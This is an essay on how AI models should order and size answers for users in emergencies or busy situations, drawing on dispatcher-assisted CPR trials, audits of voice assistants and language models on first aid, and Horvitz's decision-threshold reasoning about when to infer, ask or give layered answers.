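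The best evidence on what order to say things in comes from emergency dispatchers who coach callers through CPR (cardiopulmonary resuscitation), pressing on the chest of someone whose heart has stopped, sometimes with rescue breaths. The scoping review *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* links every 30 seconds of delay in recognising a cardiac arrest to a 3% drop in good neurological recovery. Researchers have therefore timed dispatchers' scripts closely.

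### Dispatchers and the first chest compression

Painter, Chavez and colleagues (2014), in *Changes to DA-CPR instructions*, compared two scripts with 75 people aged 40 or over from Seattle and the surrounding county. The researchers told each person that a manikin was a collapsed patient who was unconscious and not breathing. Each person then rang a study number and followed an experienced dispatcher's instructions.

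With the conventional script, the dispatcher asked for the address, the patient's age and sex, and the caller's phone number and name before asking whether the patient was conscious and breathing normally. With the revised script, the dispatcher still asked for the address near the start, but then almost immediately asked whether the patient could talk and was breathing normally. The dispatcher asked for the caller's name and phone number and the patient's sex only once CPR was under way. Callers gave the first compression after 99 seconds on average with the revised script, compared with 123 seconds with the conventional one.

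Painter and colleagues think the dispatcher saved this time by asking fewer questions before establishing that the patient needed CPR. Nearly all the information was still there, but it came later. The researchers also reworded the instructions, so the new order may not account for all 24 seconds. Because the callers already knew that the patient wasn't breathing, the trial can't show whether the new order helps people recognise a cardiac arrest.

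The rewording had mixed effects. Callers who were told to push as hard as they could, rather than to "push down firmly" to a depth of two inches, pressed deeper. They averaged 32 millimetres instead of 25, still short of the 38 millimetres that the researchers counted as sufficient. However, they had their hands in the right place for only 63% of compressions, compared with 86% for the conventional script. The revised script had dropped the phrase "right between the nipples", which may have helped callers place their hands.

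*Interventions to improve the quality of bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2019) reviewed similar manikin trials, including four led by Woollard (2003), Dias (2007), Eisenberg Chavez (2013) and Birkenes (2014). The trials used different scripts, so their times can be compared only within a row.

| Trial | Change to the script | Time to first compression | Effect on CPR |
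|---|---|---|---|
| Woollard | Left out rescue breaths | 184 s instead of 245 s | 461 compressions instead of 186, but correct hand position fell from 38% to 14% |
| Dias | Simplified the instructions for compressions | 61 s instead of 79 s | Deeper compressions, but correct hand position fell from 84% to 35% |
| Eisenberg Chavez | Left out removing the patient's clothes | 79 s instead of 109 s | No significant difference |
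| Birkenes | Added turning on the speakerphone, clearing obstacles and continuous coaching | 144 s instead of 84 s | 12 s of pauses instead of 64 s |

Callers started sooner with every shortened script, but in most of these trials, as in Painter's, they put their hands in the wrong place more often. Better wording can prevent this. In another Birkenes trial, dispatchers used the patient's arm and nipple line to describe the hand position, and none of the callers pressed on the abdomen, compared with 28% of those who heard the standard wording. When Rasmussen's team rewrote the instructions for hand position, depth and speed, callers started sooner and placed their hands correctly more often.

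The Birkenes trial of 2014 is the best argument for a longer script. Its extra instructions delayed chest compressions by a minute, but callers then paused so rarely that they made up most of that time. A dispatcher could probably get some of both benefits, an earlier start and fewer pauses, by having the caller turn on the speakerphone before their hands are busy and saving the coaching until compressions begin.

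Precise numbers don't seem to help much in instructions for chest compressions, since few people can judge two inches through someone's chest. *Instructions to "push as hard as you can"* (2008) combined two trials with 332 people. Those who heard that phrase pressed to an average depth of 36 millimetres, compared with 30 for those given a target of two inches.

In Singapore, the national dispatch centre changed its CPR instruction from "push 100 times a minute 5 cm deep" to "push hard and fast". *Simplified instructional phrasing in dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2021) compared 506 real calls from before and after the change. The average time between the instruction and the first compression fell from 34 seconds to 27, even though dispatchers had to explain the short phrase more often (in 82% of the calls where they used it, compared with 60% for the old one). Other improvements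 over the same period may have contributed, since dispatchers followed the protocol in 15% of calls before the change and 73% after it.

Callers also need the dispatcher to keep talking. In *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR* (Tippayanate, Phonkanya and colleagues, 2026), 42 Thai students without CPR training followed either a 21-step script or one with 16 single-action steps. Most stopped pressing when the dispatcher paused. With the shorter script, 90% recognised the cardiac arrest within a minute, compared with 48% with the longer one, and students reported less mental effort. They also started compressions about 70 seconds sooner, but with so few people that difference was not statistically significant. No one pressed deep enough with either script.

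The researchers deliberately left the address check out of the shorter Thai script to isolate the instructions. A real dispatcher has to check the address to send an ambulance. An assistant that can't pass the address to anyone has no reason to ask for it, and should get the user to make the emergency call.

Most of this evidence is from manikins. *Interventions to optimize dispatcher-assisted CPR instructions* (Dainty, Debaty and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 31 studies and found a lack of high-quality clinical research on any of the changes. Dispatchers are also trained and can hear the caller panting or hesitating. Still, one finding from the review would be easy to apply to an assistant. In a study of real calls, callers were more likely to agree to CPR when the dispatcher said "we are going to do CPR" than when the dispatcher asked whether they wanted to. An assistant that opens with "Would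 you like me to walk you through it?" delays the first instruction and gives the user a chance to refuse.

### Early audits of voice assistants

For years, voice assistants were not much help in emergencies. In *Can Alexa, Cortana, Google Assistant and Siri save your life*, Picard, Smith and colleagues (2020) tested four of them on first aid. According to Research2Reality, the researchers asked 123 questions based on a Canadian Red Cross guide. Google Home and Alexa did better than Siri and Cortana, but Matthew Douma, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2020) that at best Alexa and Google might help save a life "about half the time".

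In *Quality of Layperson CPR Instructions From Artificial Intelligence Voice Assistants*, Murk, Goralnick and colleagues (2023) put eight spoken questions to Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Cortana, including how to perform CPR and how to help a person without a pulse. Only nine of the 32 replies suggested calling the emergency services, and only four gave spoken instructions. According to The Independent, one reply offered a translation of "The Indian Penal Code". Some assistants sent the user to a web page, which is little use to someone pressing on a chest with both hands.

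ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, received the same eight questions as text. All its answers were relevant and six gave CPR steps, but chatbots of that period were inconsistent. *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, a review, describes a test in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot had to guide a bystander who wasn't sure whether the victim was breathing. Bing failed to ask for the address in five of ten attempts. In another test, between a quarter and nearly half of its replies about heart attacks contained incorrect advice.

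### Language models on first aid and urgency

By 2025, the leading models could usually recognise an emergency in a written description, but their instructions were often incomplete. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management* (West, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old, on five cases (a drowning, an animal bite, an opioid overdose, a lightning strike and frostbite), running each case three times. Both models scored the maximum of 2 for identifying the problem and for judging its urgency, but for completeness Claude scored 1.5 and GPT-4o 1.3.

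In *HandsOnAid*, Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026) tested whether a small model that runs on a phone without a network could give first aid advice. They started with Gemma 2B, which is far weaker than the assistants most people use, and trained it further on 5,550 short questions and answers. Four leading AI models from other companies scored the original and retrained models' answers to 41 new questions on a scale from 0 to 5. The training cut the average answer from 134 words to 43 and raised the average score from 1.26 to 2.34. At least one judge found a dangerous instruction in 16 of the original model's answers and in nine of the retrained model's.

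Shorter answers may not have caused the improvement, because the training also changed what the model advised. Salvi and colleagues asked the model for a fuller answer whenever the first was too short, but the score did not really improve. However, the average answer grew by only two words, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of length. The best version scored 2.51, and none of its answers counted as complete.

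An answer that only told the user to call emergency services could score no more than 2, because the system is meant for places where help may not come. On the phone itself, the first words took about seven seconds to appear and the whole answer about 15. That initial delay leaves even less time for an introduction.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) tested how well OpenAI's consumer health tool judges urgency, using 60 cases written by doctors and 16 variations of each. The tool recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It did recognise classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026).

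The order of information is also part of the problem. Digital Health Insights describes a case in which ChatGPT Health explained the danger to a patient with signs of early respiratory failure, then advised waiting. Someone who read only the recommendation would have stayed at home.

OpenAI replied that the product is for people who ask follow-up questions, not for a single response, according to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gives a stronger reason to be careful with the 52% figure. It tested six leading models on the same 60 cases in four formats, and the figure did not hold up across the formats. Much of it depended on the required answer format and on how markers converted ordinary prose into one of four levels of urgency. So the 52% is not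 a good estimate of how often people get unsafe advice in an ordinary conversation, though the mistakes in individual cases were real.

An assistant can't rely on its own confidence to catch an emergency it has underestimated. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 cases where they treated a psychiatric emergency as less urgent than it was.

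These studies mostly measured whether an answer included the right advice, not where in the answer it appeared. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of test conversations about health, does score where it appears. According to criteria reproduced in *Hulu-Med* (2025), a good answer to an emergency refers the user to care in its first few sentences. For a case about an unresponsive neighbour, the marking notes describe instructions to look for clues as distracting. The user can look for clues once the ambulance crew is with the neighbour.

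### A pan of oil on fire

Suppose someone says, "The oil in my pan is on fire, what do I do?" Both answers below are made up, but the left one follows a common pattern of giving some background, listing options and offering to say more.

| Typical answer | Reordered answer |
|---|---|
| Oil fires can be dangerous, so try to stay calm. Cooking oil catches fire when it gets too hot, often because someone has left the pan unattended. Start by judging how big the fire is. If it is small and still inside the pan, turn off the heat. You can then smother the flames with a metal lid, a baking sheet or a fire blanket. Baking soda can also help, but flour can make things worse. Never pour water on an oil fire, because it can spread the flames. If the fire grows or you feel unsafe, leave the house and call the emergency services. Would you like some tips on preventing kitchen fires? | Turn off the heat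 if you can reach it safely. Slide a metal lid over the pan and leave it there. Never use water. If you can't cover it, or it keeps burning, get out, shut the door and call the fire service. Are you hurt? |

The typical answer is correct, but a voice reading it at 150 words a minute takes about 18 seconds to reach turning off the heat and 30 seconds to reach the warning about water. By then, the user may well have filled a jug with water. The whole reordered answer takes about 18 seconds.

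The answer starts with the action that stops the harm, which is cutting off the heat and air. It then gives the one thing not to do, which is use water, followed by the call for help. Water needs its own warning because most people reach for it when they see a fire, and in a pan of burning oil it sinks, boils at once and throws the oil out as a spray of fire. The answer doesn't need to explain this, and it uses "leave it there" in place of a separate warning about carrying the pan.

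The question comes last because asking it first would delay everything else, as asking for the caller's name and phone number did in the dispatcher trial. The answer to "Are you hurt?" also helps the assistant decide what to say next. If the user has a burn, the assistant can tell them to hold it under cool running water.

What to say first depends partly on the emergency and on what the user has said. If the user adds "I'm getting some water", the answer should begin "No water". If someone has collapsed, the answer should first say to call emergency services, since putting the phone on speaker leaves the caller's hands free. The European Resuscitation Council's 2025 guidelines (in a copy hosted by Certifico) advise calling for any unresponsive person and checking their breathing while waiting for the call to be answered.

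The right advice also depends on the user's country. American fire-safety advice generally includes putting a lid on the pan. British fire services tend to discourage people from tackling the fire at all, and advise them to turn off the heat if that is safe, leave, close the door and call 999. An assistant that knows the user is in Britain should leave out the lid, which also shortens its answer.

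### A live emergency or a question about one

Someone who asks about oil fires may be studying for a food safety exam or writing a novel. Picard's team varied the wording of its questions, and the variants show how hard it can be to tell whether someone is in an emergency. "How can I tell if someone is having a heart attack?" could easily come from a curious person, while "I'm having a heart attack" almost certainly means an emergency. "What do I do if someone is having a heart attack?" falls in between, because it could come from a first aid student or from someone trying to help a stranger.

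The present tense and particular details, such as "the pan", "my son" or "he's gone blue", suggest a live emergency. So do clipped messages and, if the model receives sound, a smoke alarm in the background. An emergency is less likely if the user mentions an exam, a character or a chapter, asks why something happens, or requests a certain number of words. A question about oil fires in the middle of a long conversation about a screenplay is probably about the screenplay.

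A user's calm tone is poor evidence of how serious an emergency is. In the ChatGPT Health study, playing down the symptoms strongly shifted the tool's advice towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. If a user says "It's only a small fire", the instructions should still come just as early in the answer.

When cues don't show whether a user is in an emergency, an answer can serve both kinds of user by starting with what to do. For example, an answer to "What happens if you put water on burning oil?" might begin, "Never do it. If a pan is on fire now, turn off the heat, cover it and keep water away." It can then explain the steam and the spray. This order delays a student by a few seconds but immediately gives someone at the stove what they need. An openly fictional request, such as a novelist asking for a kitchen fire scene, doesn't need this opening because the situation is already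 clear.

### What a short answer must keep

Short answers may leave out a warning. This happened often enough to take seriously in the spoken replies about a fall downstairs that Lee and colleagues collected.

A sentence is *critical content*, which an answer must keep at any length, if someone could be badly hurt or the emergency would continue without it. This test assumes that the user does everything the rest of the answer says and otherwise follows their instincts. In an answer about an oil fire, "Never use water" is critical because people's instinct is to use water. "Stay calm" and the explanation of why oil catches fire are not critical.

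In a cardiac arrest, the patient's age is critical because it changes the instructions. According to *Telephone-Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Guided by a Telecommunicator*, a caller without experience should give only chest compressions, unless the patient is a child, who needs rescue breaths too. In the revised Seattle script, the question about age still comes before CPR, but the question about the phone number now comes after it. Breathing also matters more after an opioid overdose, according to CHEST Physician's account of the 2025 American guidelines. An assistant therefore shouldn't shorten every answer about cardiac arrest to "push hard and fast".

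Critical information has to come before the user needs it, but it doesn't all have to come first. Salvi and colleagues give a model answer for a forearm wound that is still bleeding after ten minutes of firm pressure. It includes where to put a tourniquet, how tight to make it, and instructions to note the time and leave the tourniquet on.

| Emergency | Needed at once | Critical, but can follow |
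|---|---|---|
| Burning oil | Heat off, lid on, no water | Leave the lid on until the pan is cold |
| Forearm wound that pressure has not stopped | Tourniquet 5 to 7 cm above the wound, not over a joint | Write down the time and don't take it off |
| Burn | Cool running water | Keep going for 20 minutes |
| Adult who is unresponsive and not breathing normally | Call, then press hard and fast in the middle of the chest | Don't stop until help takes over |

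This makes the objection easier to answer. The assistant can give the first action with any warning that applies to it, then add the rest while the user is doing it. If the user is likely to put the phone down after the first reply, that reply also has to include what is in the later column.

Scoring rules can help enforce this. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), good marks elsewhere can't cancel a confirmed breach of a critical safety requirement. Salvi and colleagues similarly limit an answer to a score of 0 or 1 if it includes any of twelve dangerous instructions, such as pulling out an embedded object or giving food or water to an unconscious person. But this rule mainly catches bad advice. An answer that leaves out one or two important steps can still score 3, so evaluating short answers would also require a list of what each one must contain.

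A list of dangerous first-aid instructions has to vary by country. The twelve dangerous instructions include abdominal thrusts for choking because the marking follows Australian and New Zealand guidelines, which call for back blows and then chest thrusts. American guidelines recommend abdominal thrusts for choking adults.

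## Choosing whether to infer, ask or cover both cases

An answer about burning oil can open with what to do, because someone who asks while writing an essay loses only a few seconds. For most questions, it's harder to suit both kinds of user. A full answer about wine stains slows down someone standing at the sink, but a one-line answer gives someone at a desk too little. An assistant that can't tell which of them is asking can guess, ask, or word its answer to suit both. It can also leave the length of its answers to a setting instead of adapting.

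### Friends, defaults and settings

Huang and colleagues want assistants to infer the user's situation. They argue that people don't tell their friends how to talk to them, and that "we should not need to configure conversational assistants during each interaction". Their examples go beyond length to include an assistant that knows the user is near a computer and might send an email instead of speaking through a smart speaker. The best argument for inferring is that the people who most need a different answer are often the least able to ask for one, such as a cook who can't open a settings menu with raw chicken on both hands.

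An assistant is less like a friend than it seems, because a friend in the kitchen can see the chicken, while an assistant often has only the user's words. In that respect it is like the phone callers in Charlton's study, who didn't slow their talk near hazards. Friends also ask questions. In *Act or Clarify?* (2026), people rated how likely various reactions to a request were. Both uncertainty and cost affected how likely they rated asking a question relative to acting, though cost had the smaller effect.

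OpenAI took nearly the opposite view in the first version of its *Model Spec* (2024), which describes how its models should behave. Its example is a request for code, which a model could answer with code alone or with a chatty explanation as well. OpenAI wrote that the best behaviour is hard to derive, that it is "impractical for the model to do this on the fly", and that users benefit from stable defaults. Users and developers can override these defaults.

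OpenAI's reasoning also applies to drivers and cooks, though it was not discussing them. People can plan around an assistant when they know what to expect from it. If its answers are brief one day and long the next, they may not know why. The "on the fly" part of the argument is weaker now that many models reason before they answer, but the point about stability still holds, and reasoning takes time that a busy listener may not have.

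The same document describes a setting for a related problem, which is whether a person or a program will read the model's output. The developer already knows this and could mark the conversation as interactive or not, so the model would not have to guess. The model would chat and ask questions in interactive conversations and return only the requested output in others.

In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether to build software agents that guess what people want or better controls for people to use themselves. Pattie Maes and Ben Shneiderman published a debate on the subject in 1997. With a control, the software doesn't have to guess the user's situation, but the user has to remember to change the setting. For example, a driving mode that shortens answers doesn't help a driver who forgets to turn it on, and it keeps answers short at home if they forget to turn it off.

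### The threshold

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) argued for combining the two approaches and worked out when a program should act on a guess. His test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook that used the text of an email to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It learned from about 500 relevant and 500 irrelevant messages. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

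Horvitz began with four outcomes, since the user either has a given goal or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. Weighting the utilities by the probability that the user has the goal gives the expected utility of acting and of not acting. The two are equal at one probability, *p\**. The program should act if the probability of the goal is above *p\** and hold back if it is below.

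The same reasoning works for the length of an answer. Let *p* be the chance that the user is constrained, *M* the cost of a miss (a long answer to a constrained user) and *F* the cost of a false alarm (a short answer to a free one). An answer that suits the user costs nothing. The long answer then costs *p* × *M* on average, and the short answer costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. The short answer is cheaper when

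*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the assistant should go with the likelier case. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.1, so it can be right to treat people as drivers even when they probably aren't driving.

Horvitz notes that the threshold falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm, and rises when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted interruption is worse. For a chatbot, being deep in another task lowers the threshold instead. LookOut had to decide whether to interrupt, but a chatbot's user has already asked for something, so being busy with another task mostly makes a long reply more of a burden.

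### Four options compared

Suppose that *M* is 9 and *F* is 1. The assistant can also ask a question first, with a penalty of 0.5 for the delay and the effort of replying. Or it can give a *layered answer*, a short answer that stands alone, followed by an offer of more. Suppose the penalty for this is 0.2 for a free user, who has to request the rest, and 0.5 for a busy user, who has to listen to the offer. All these numbers are illustrative.

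| | Average cost | When *p* = 0.3 | When *p* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 9*p* | 2.7 | 0.18 |
| Short answer | 1 − *p* | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Question first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Layered answer | 0.2(1 − *p*) + 0.5*p* | 0.29 | 0.206 |

When *p* is 0.3, as it might be for a spoken question with a tap running, the layered answer is clearly best, and the long answer has nine times its expected loss. When *p* is 0.02, as it might be for a question typed on a laptop, the long answer is slightly better than the layered one. With these loss values, the long answer is best when *p* is below about 0.023, the layered answer from there to about 0.62, and the short answer alone above that.

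In this example, the layered answer is always at least as good as asking. Without it, asking would be best at probabilities between about 6% and 50%. Horvitz found the same pattern when he added dialogue to his analysis, with one threshold between doing nothing and asking and a higher one between asking and acting. More recently, the survey *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) proposes that glasses should stay silent, ask for confirmation or step in depending on their confidence, the privacy of the matter and the social setting.

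The rule narrows the disagreement between OpenAI and Huang's team. Someone who types a long question about a tenancy agreement on a laptop is very unlikely to be driving, so the assistant should give the same full answer it would give under a stable default. It should depart from that default only when a cue raises *p*.

Horvitz also anticipated the layered answer. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the user to do the rest. He recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when a program is unsure, because users then have less to undo.

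### Guessing the costs and the probability

Nobody has measured the values in the table. They also put different kinds of harm on one scale, since a false alarm mostly irritates people and a miss can injure them. If *M* is 3 instead of 9, the threshold between the long and short answers rises from 10% to 25%, and the long answer is better than the layered one until *p* reaches about 7%.

The ranking at *p* = 0.3 holds for a wide range of *M* and *F*. With the other values unchanged, the layered answer beats the long one when *M* is above about 1, and beats the short one when *F* is above about 0.4. A designer who can't say whether a miss is five or fifty times as bad as a false alarm would still reach the same decision.

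The probability is also hard to estimate, even in a car full of sensors. Semmens, Martelaro and colleagues (2019), in *Is Now A Good Time?*, had 63 people drive a 26-kilometre loop of motorway, suburban and city roads. Every 30 to 120 seconds, a recorded voice asked, "Is now a good time?" Drivers were told to imagine that the car had useful but not critical information for them. Of 2,734 responses, 77.9% were yes and 19.9% were no. Some drivers always said yes, while several said yes less than half the time.

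Drivers tended to say yes when they had stopped or were driving straight at a steady speed, and no when they were turning, merging or lost. They said no 19% of the time on the planned route and 33% of the time off it. The researchers then trained software to predict the answers from the car's speed, steering, brake and accelerator. When they set it to detect 80% of the bad moments, it left only 35% of the good ones available for talking.

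Under the illustrative penalties, using sensors to choose the answer's length helps little. Of every 100 moments, about 80 are good and 20 are bad. Always giving the long answer leads to a total penalty of 180, and always giving the short one leads to 80. The software misses four bad moments, for a penalty of 36, and shortens the answer at 52 good ones, for a penalty of 52. Its total of 88 is slightly worse than always being brief. A different setting might do better, but giving a layered answer every time has a total penalty of 26 and needs no sensors.

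This calculation overstates the case for long answers. Drivers who said yes had agreed only to hear something, which need not last a minute, and drivers in Monk's study did not seem to notice the load that conversation added. Knowing that it is in a car probably matters more to an assistant than anything it could learn from the pedals.

### What a question costs

A fixed penalty of 0.5 for asking is unrealistic, and Horvitz's version has separate values for asking someone who has the goal and someone who doesn't. A reader can answer a question with a click, while a driver has to think and speak, and speaking appears to interfere with driving more than listening does. If the penalty is 0.5 for a reader and 2 for a driver, the average at *p* = 0.3 is 0.95, and the assistant would do better to give the short answer without asking.

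If the user didn't reply, LookOut waited for a time based on how likely they were to want the service, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. A voice assistant that gets no answer to "Short version or the whole thing?" should probably give the short version, since the user may be paying attention to something else.

A system that asks before answering can also ask about the wrong ambiguity, as happened in some of the failures examined in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025). Someone on a ladder can truthfully answer no to "Are you driving?" and then get a page of text. It is better to ask how long an answer the user wants than to ask about their situation. "Short version or the whole thing?" works for both the driver and the person on the ladder, and neither has to reveal what they are doing.

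In *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023), three people judged each of 100 ambiguous questions, choosing between reading the answers to every interpretation and answering one clarifying question first. They generally preferred the clarifying question. All three agreed on reading every answer only for some questions with three or fewer interpretations. That exception matters here because there are usually just two possibilities to cover, that the user is busy or that they aren't. The judges also had time to compare the options, and a person holding a dripping shirt might choose differently.

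Better questions may even demand more from the user. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), participants using an assistant trained to clarify answered fewer questions and got better results, but they wrote longer replies. The longer replies are worthwhile for someone at a keyboard but may not be for someone driving.

Being asked questions first can also make people less careful with the answer they get. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone received three answers of about 200 words, and two of the three broke a requirement shown on the screen beside them. For example, one suggested a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed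 within one week.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better, but they did not trust it more in general. They were most easily misled about the things the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of faulty answers when the fault was in a part of the decision covered by a question, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. Someone who had just told the assistant they would fit the lock themselves received an answer that respected this, and was less likely to notice the delivery date.

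Part of the effect may be reasonable, because the answers that followed questions fitted people's preferences better. The reading times also leave out the time spent on the questions, and the participants sat at a screen and answered questions about their tastes, not their situation. Still, the result suggests a risk in having an assistant ask "Are your hands free?" A cook who has answered may assume that the short reply takes everything into account, and has little chance to check it.

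### Cheaper ways to ask

An assistant can make a question less demanding by changing its form. *Sensible Agent* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for augmented-reality headsets that offers help unprompted and adapts how it asks. When several kinds of help seem plausible, it offers a short list. When one is likely, it asks a yes-or-no question, and when one is nearly certain, it shows only an icon. The user can reply by nodding, looking at a button, making a hand gesture or saying "uh-huh", and the prototype turns off reply methods that don't suit the moment, such as speech in a noisy place.

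Ten people tried the prototype and found it took less effort than an assistant they had to speak to. In an earlier workshop, a participant described rushing somewhere and having no "mental capacity to have a full blown conversation with an agent". The researchers still had to enter some facts by hand, including how urgent the task was. The prototype also needs a headset, although some earphones already let people handle calls by moving their heads.

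The assistant can also state its guess and carry on, as in "I'll keep this short in case you're driving." The user can correct it but doesn't have to reply. *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces an OpenAI rule that recommends this as an alternative to trivial questions. The rule also tells the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking.

How well this works depends on how easily the user can correct a mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that compares the value of asking now with the value of acting and letting the user correct the result, and it favours acting when correction is easy. A short answer is easy to correct if the user can tell that something is missing, because they can ask for more, but they won't ask for a warning they don't know exists.

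### Offers of more

There is less evidence on offering to say more than on asking questions, and most of it is indirect. A listener who gets an offer knows there is more to hear, which would have helped the cooks who missed the last step of a recipe because they didn't know there was one.

The form of the offer matters for the same reason as the form of a question. A polite driver may feel obliged to answer "Would you like to hear about different fabrics?", whereas "There's more on silk if you need it" doesn't call for a reply. An offer after every answer would soon become tiresome, so the assistant should probably leave it out when it has nothing useful to add, such as when the user asks for the population of the United States.

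The layered answer is the best choice in the table only if its first layer can stand alone. Suppose the first layer on wine stains recommends white vinegar and the second warns against combining it with bleach. If half of the busy users stop listening after the first layer, and not hearing the warning is as bad for them as a miss, the average loss for a busy user rises from 0.5 to 5. At *p* = 0.3, the layered answer then has an average loss of 1.64, more than twice that of a short answer that includes the warning. Critical content therefore has to go in the first layer, even if that makes it a sentence longer.

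Some answers can't be layered. A comparison of two mortgages has no first sentence that a person could safely act on, and a summary of a poem is no use to someone who wants the poem. If someone asks for the mortgage comparison while driving, the best response is probably an offer to go through it later.

### When the user has already decided

Users who state their situation or their preferences remove much of the need for the calculation, but the two kinds of statement affect different parts of it. "I'm driving" and "I'm the passenger" push *p* close to 1 and 0 respectively. "I like short answers" gives no information about the situation but makes a false alarm nearly harmless, so *F* falls and brevity is almost always the better choice. An assistant with a memory should store the two kinds separately. If it stores "I'm driving" as a lasting preference for short answers, it will give the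 same person clipped replies at a desk the next morning.

A direct request about the current answer should override any inference. If someone says "give me the full version", the assistant should give it, even if a running tap suggests that the user's hands are wet. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly ranks instructions above its general assumptions about what people want, such as that they prefer not to answer trivial questions, because these assumptions "serve as defaults only".

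Standing preferences are harder to apply because the user's situation may have changed since they were set. Someone may have asked for detailed answers while working at a desk in January, then connected the phone to a car in June. If the preference for detail triples *F* to 3, the threshold rises only from 0.1 to 0.25, and *p* is usually well above that when the phone is connected to a car. The assistant should therefore give the short answer first for that trip and return to the old preference when the phone disconnects. If the driver asks for the whole explanation during the trip, the assistant should treat that as a new decision. It can mention that the explanation can wait, then give it in short stretches.

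Under the 2024 Model Spec, a developer's instructions take precedence over a user's when they conflict, so a carmaker could cap the length of replies even if the driver asks for longer ones. This cap makes sense as a safety limit while the car is moving. If it is just a style preference, it would frustrate passengers, and the developer can avoid this by telling the model that users may ask for more.

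Horvitz let LookOut's users enter their own values for the outcomes, set the two thresholds directly, or switch off automatic help and have an icon show a red check mark whenever LookOut would have stepped in. Few people would want to enter numbers like these on a phone, but a chatbot could adapt the check mark by giving its normal answer with a small "short version" button beside it and learning from how often the user presses it. Drivers, who have asked researchers for simple ways to mute or pause an assistant, would need a spoken equivalent.

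No preference or setting should remove critical content. A user who has asked for one-line answers should still get a second line when it carries a safety warning.

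## What a wrong inference costs

The example in the last section treated every false alarm as equally harmful, but in practice some do more harm than others. A passenger who gets the one-line answer meant for a driver loses a few seconds asking for the rest. A blind person who does everything by voice could get clipped answers in every conversation. Some wrong guesses also do harm unrelated to length, such as when an assistant remarks on what the user is wearing.

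### Passengers mistaken for drivers

Suppose a passenger asks an assistant to compare two hotels for the night. The phone is connected to the car and moving at motorway speed, so the assistant assumes the passenger is driving, answers in one sentence and suggests asking again after parking. This mistake is easy to make because phones' built-in software can detect a moving vehicle but can't tell drivers from passengers, as Knutson, Kramer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Automatically identifying a mobile phone user's position within a vehicle*. Apps that limit phone use at the wheel therefore usually let passengers switch them off by hand.

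NHTSA, the US road safety agency, faced the same problem when it proposed a "Driver Mode" that would lock distracting functions on phones. In its 2016 Federal Register notice, it preferred a mode that comes on automatically and can be turned off by the user. But it accepted one that drivers turn on themselves as a temporary alternative, because automatic activation might be "overly annoying" until phones could reliably recognise the driver.

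Apple chose automatic activation a year later. According to MacRumors, the Do Not Disturb While Driving feature in iOS 11 came on whenever the phone detected a vehicle's acceleration, and passengers had to tell the phone they weren't driving by tapping a button that Apple's *iPhone User Guide* calls "I'm Not Driving". iPhone owners can now choose what turns the feature on. Apple's *Use Driving Focus on your iPhone to concentrate on the road* lists three automatic options, none of which identifies the driver: detected motion, a connection to the car's Bluetooth, and a connection to CarPlay. Owners can also turn the feature on by hand.

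Researchers have tried many ways to do that. *Preventing Handheld Phone Distraction for Drivers by Sensing the Gripping Hand* (2021) surveys several, and NHTSA and Knutson's team describe others.

| Signal | How it reveals the seat | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beeps from the car's speakers | The phone times which speaker's beep arrives first | Needs control of the car's stereo |
| Acceleration in bends | A phone on the outside of a bend follows a wider arc and accelerates more | Separates left from right, not front from back |
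| Movements while getting in | Drivers and passengers lead with different feet and pull the seat belt in opposite directions | The phone has to be on the person at the time |
| Sensors in the seats | The user's body conducts a signal between the phone and the seat | Needs special seats |
| The phone's rear camera | The view of the cabin differs from each seat | The phone has to be out, with the lens uncovered |

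Knutson and colleagues report that earlier methods of telling drivers from passengers using Bluetooth or the sensors in phones and cars were at most 93% accurate. Their own method uses the camera, with an image classifier trained on photographs from every seat of cars and trucks at used-car dealerships, in light ranging from full sun to night. On 1,686 photographs from vehicles it had not trained on, the classifier was right 94.9% of the time. Most of those photographs came from passenger seats, so always answering "passenger" would have been right about 69% of the time. The vehicles were presumably parked, so the result may not hold for a phone in a dashboard mount on a real journey.

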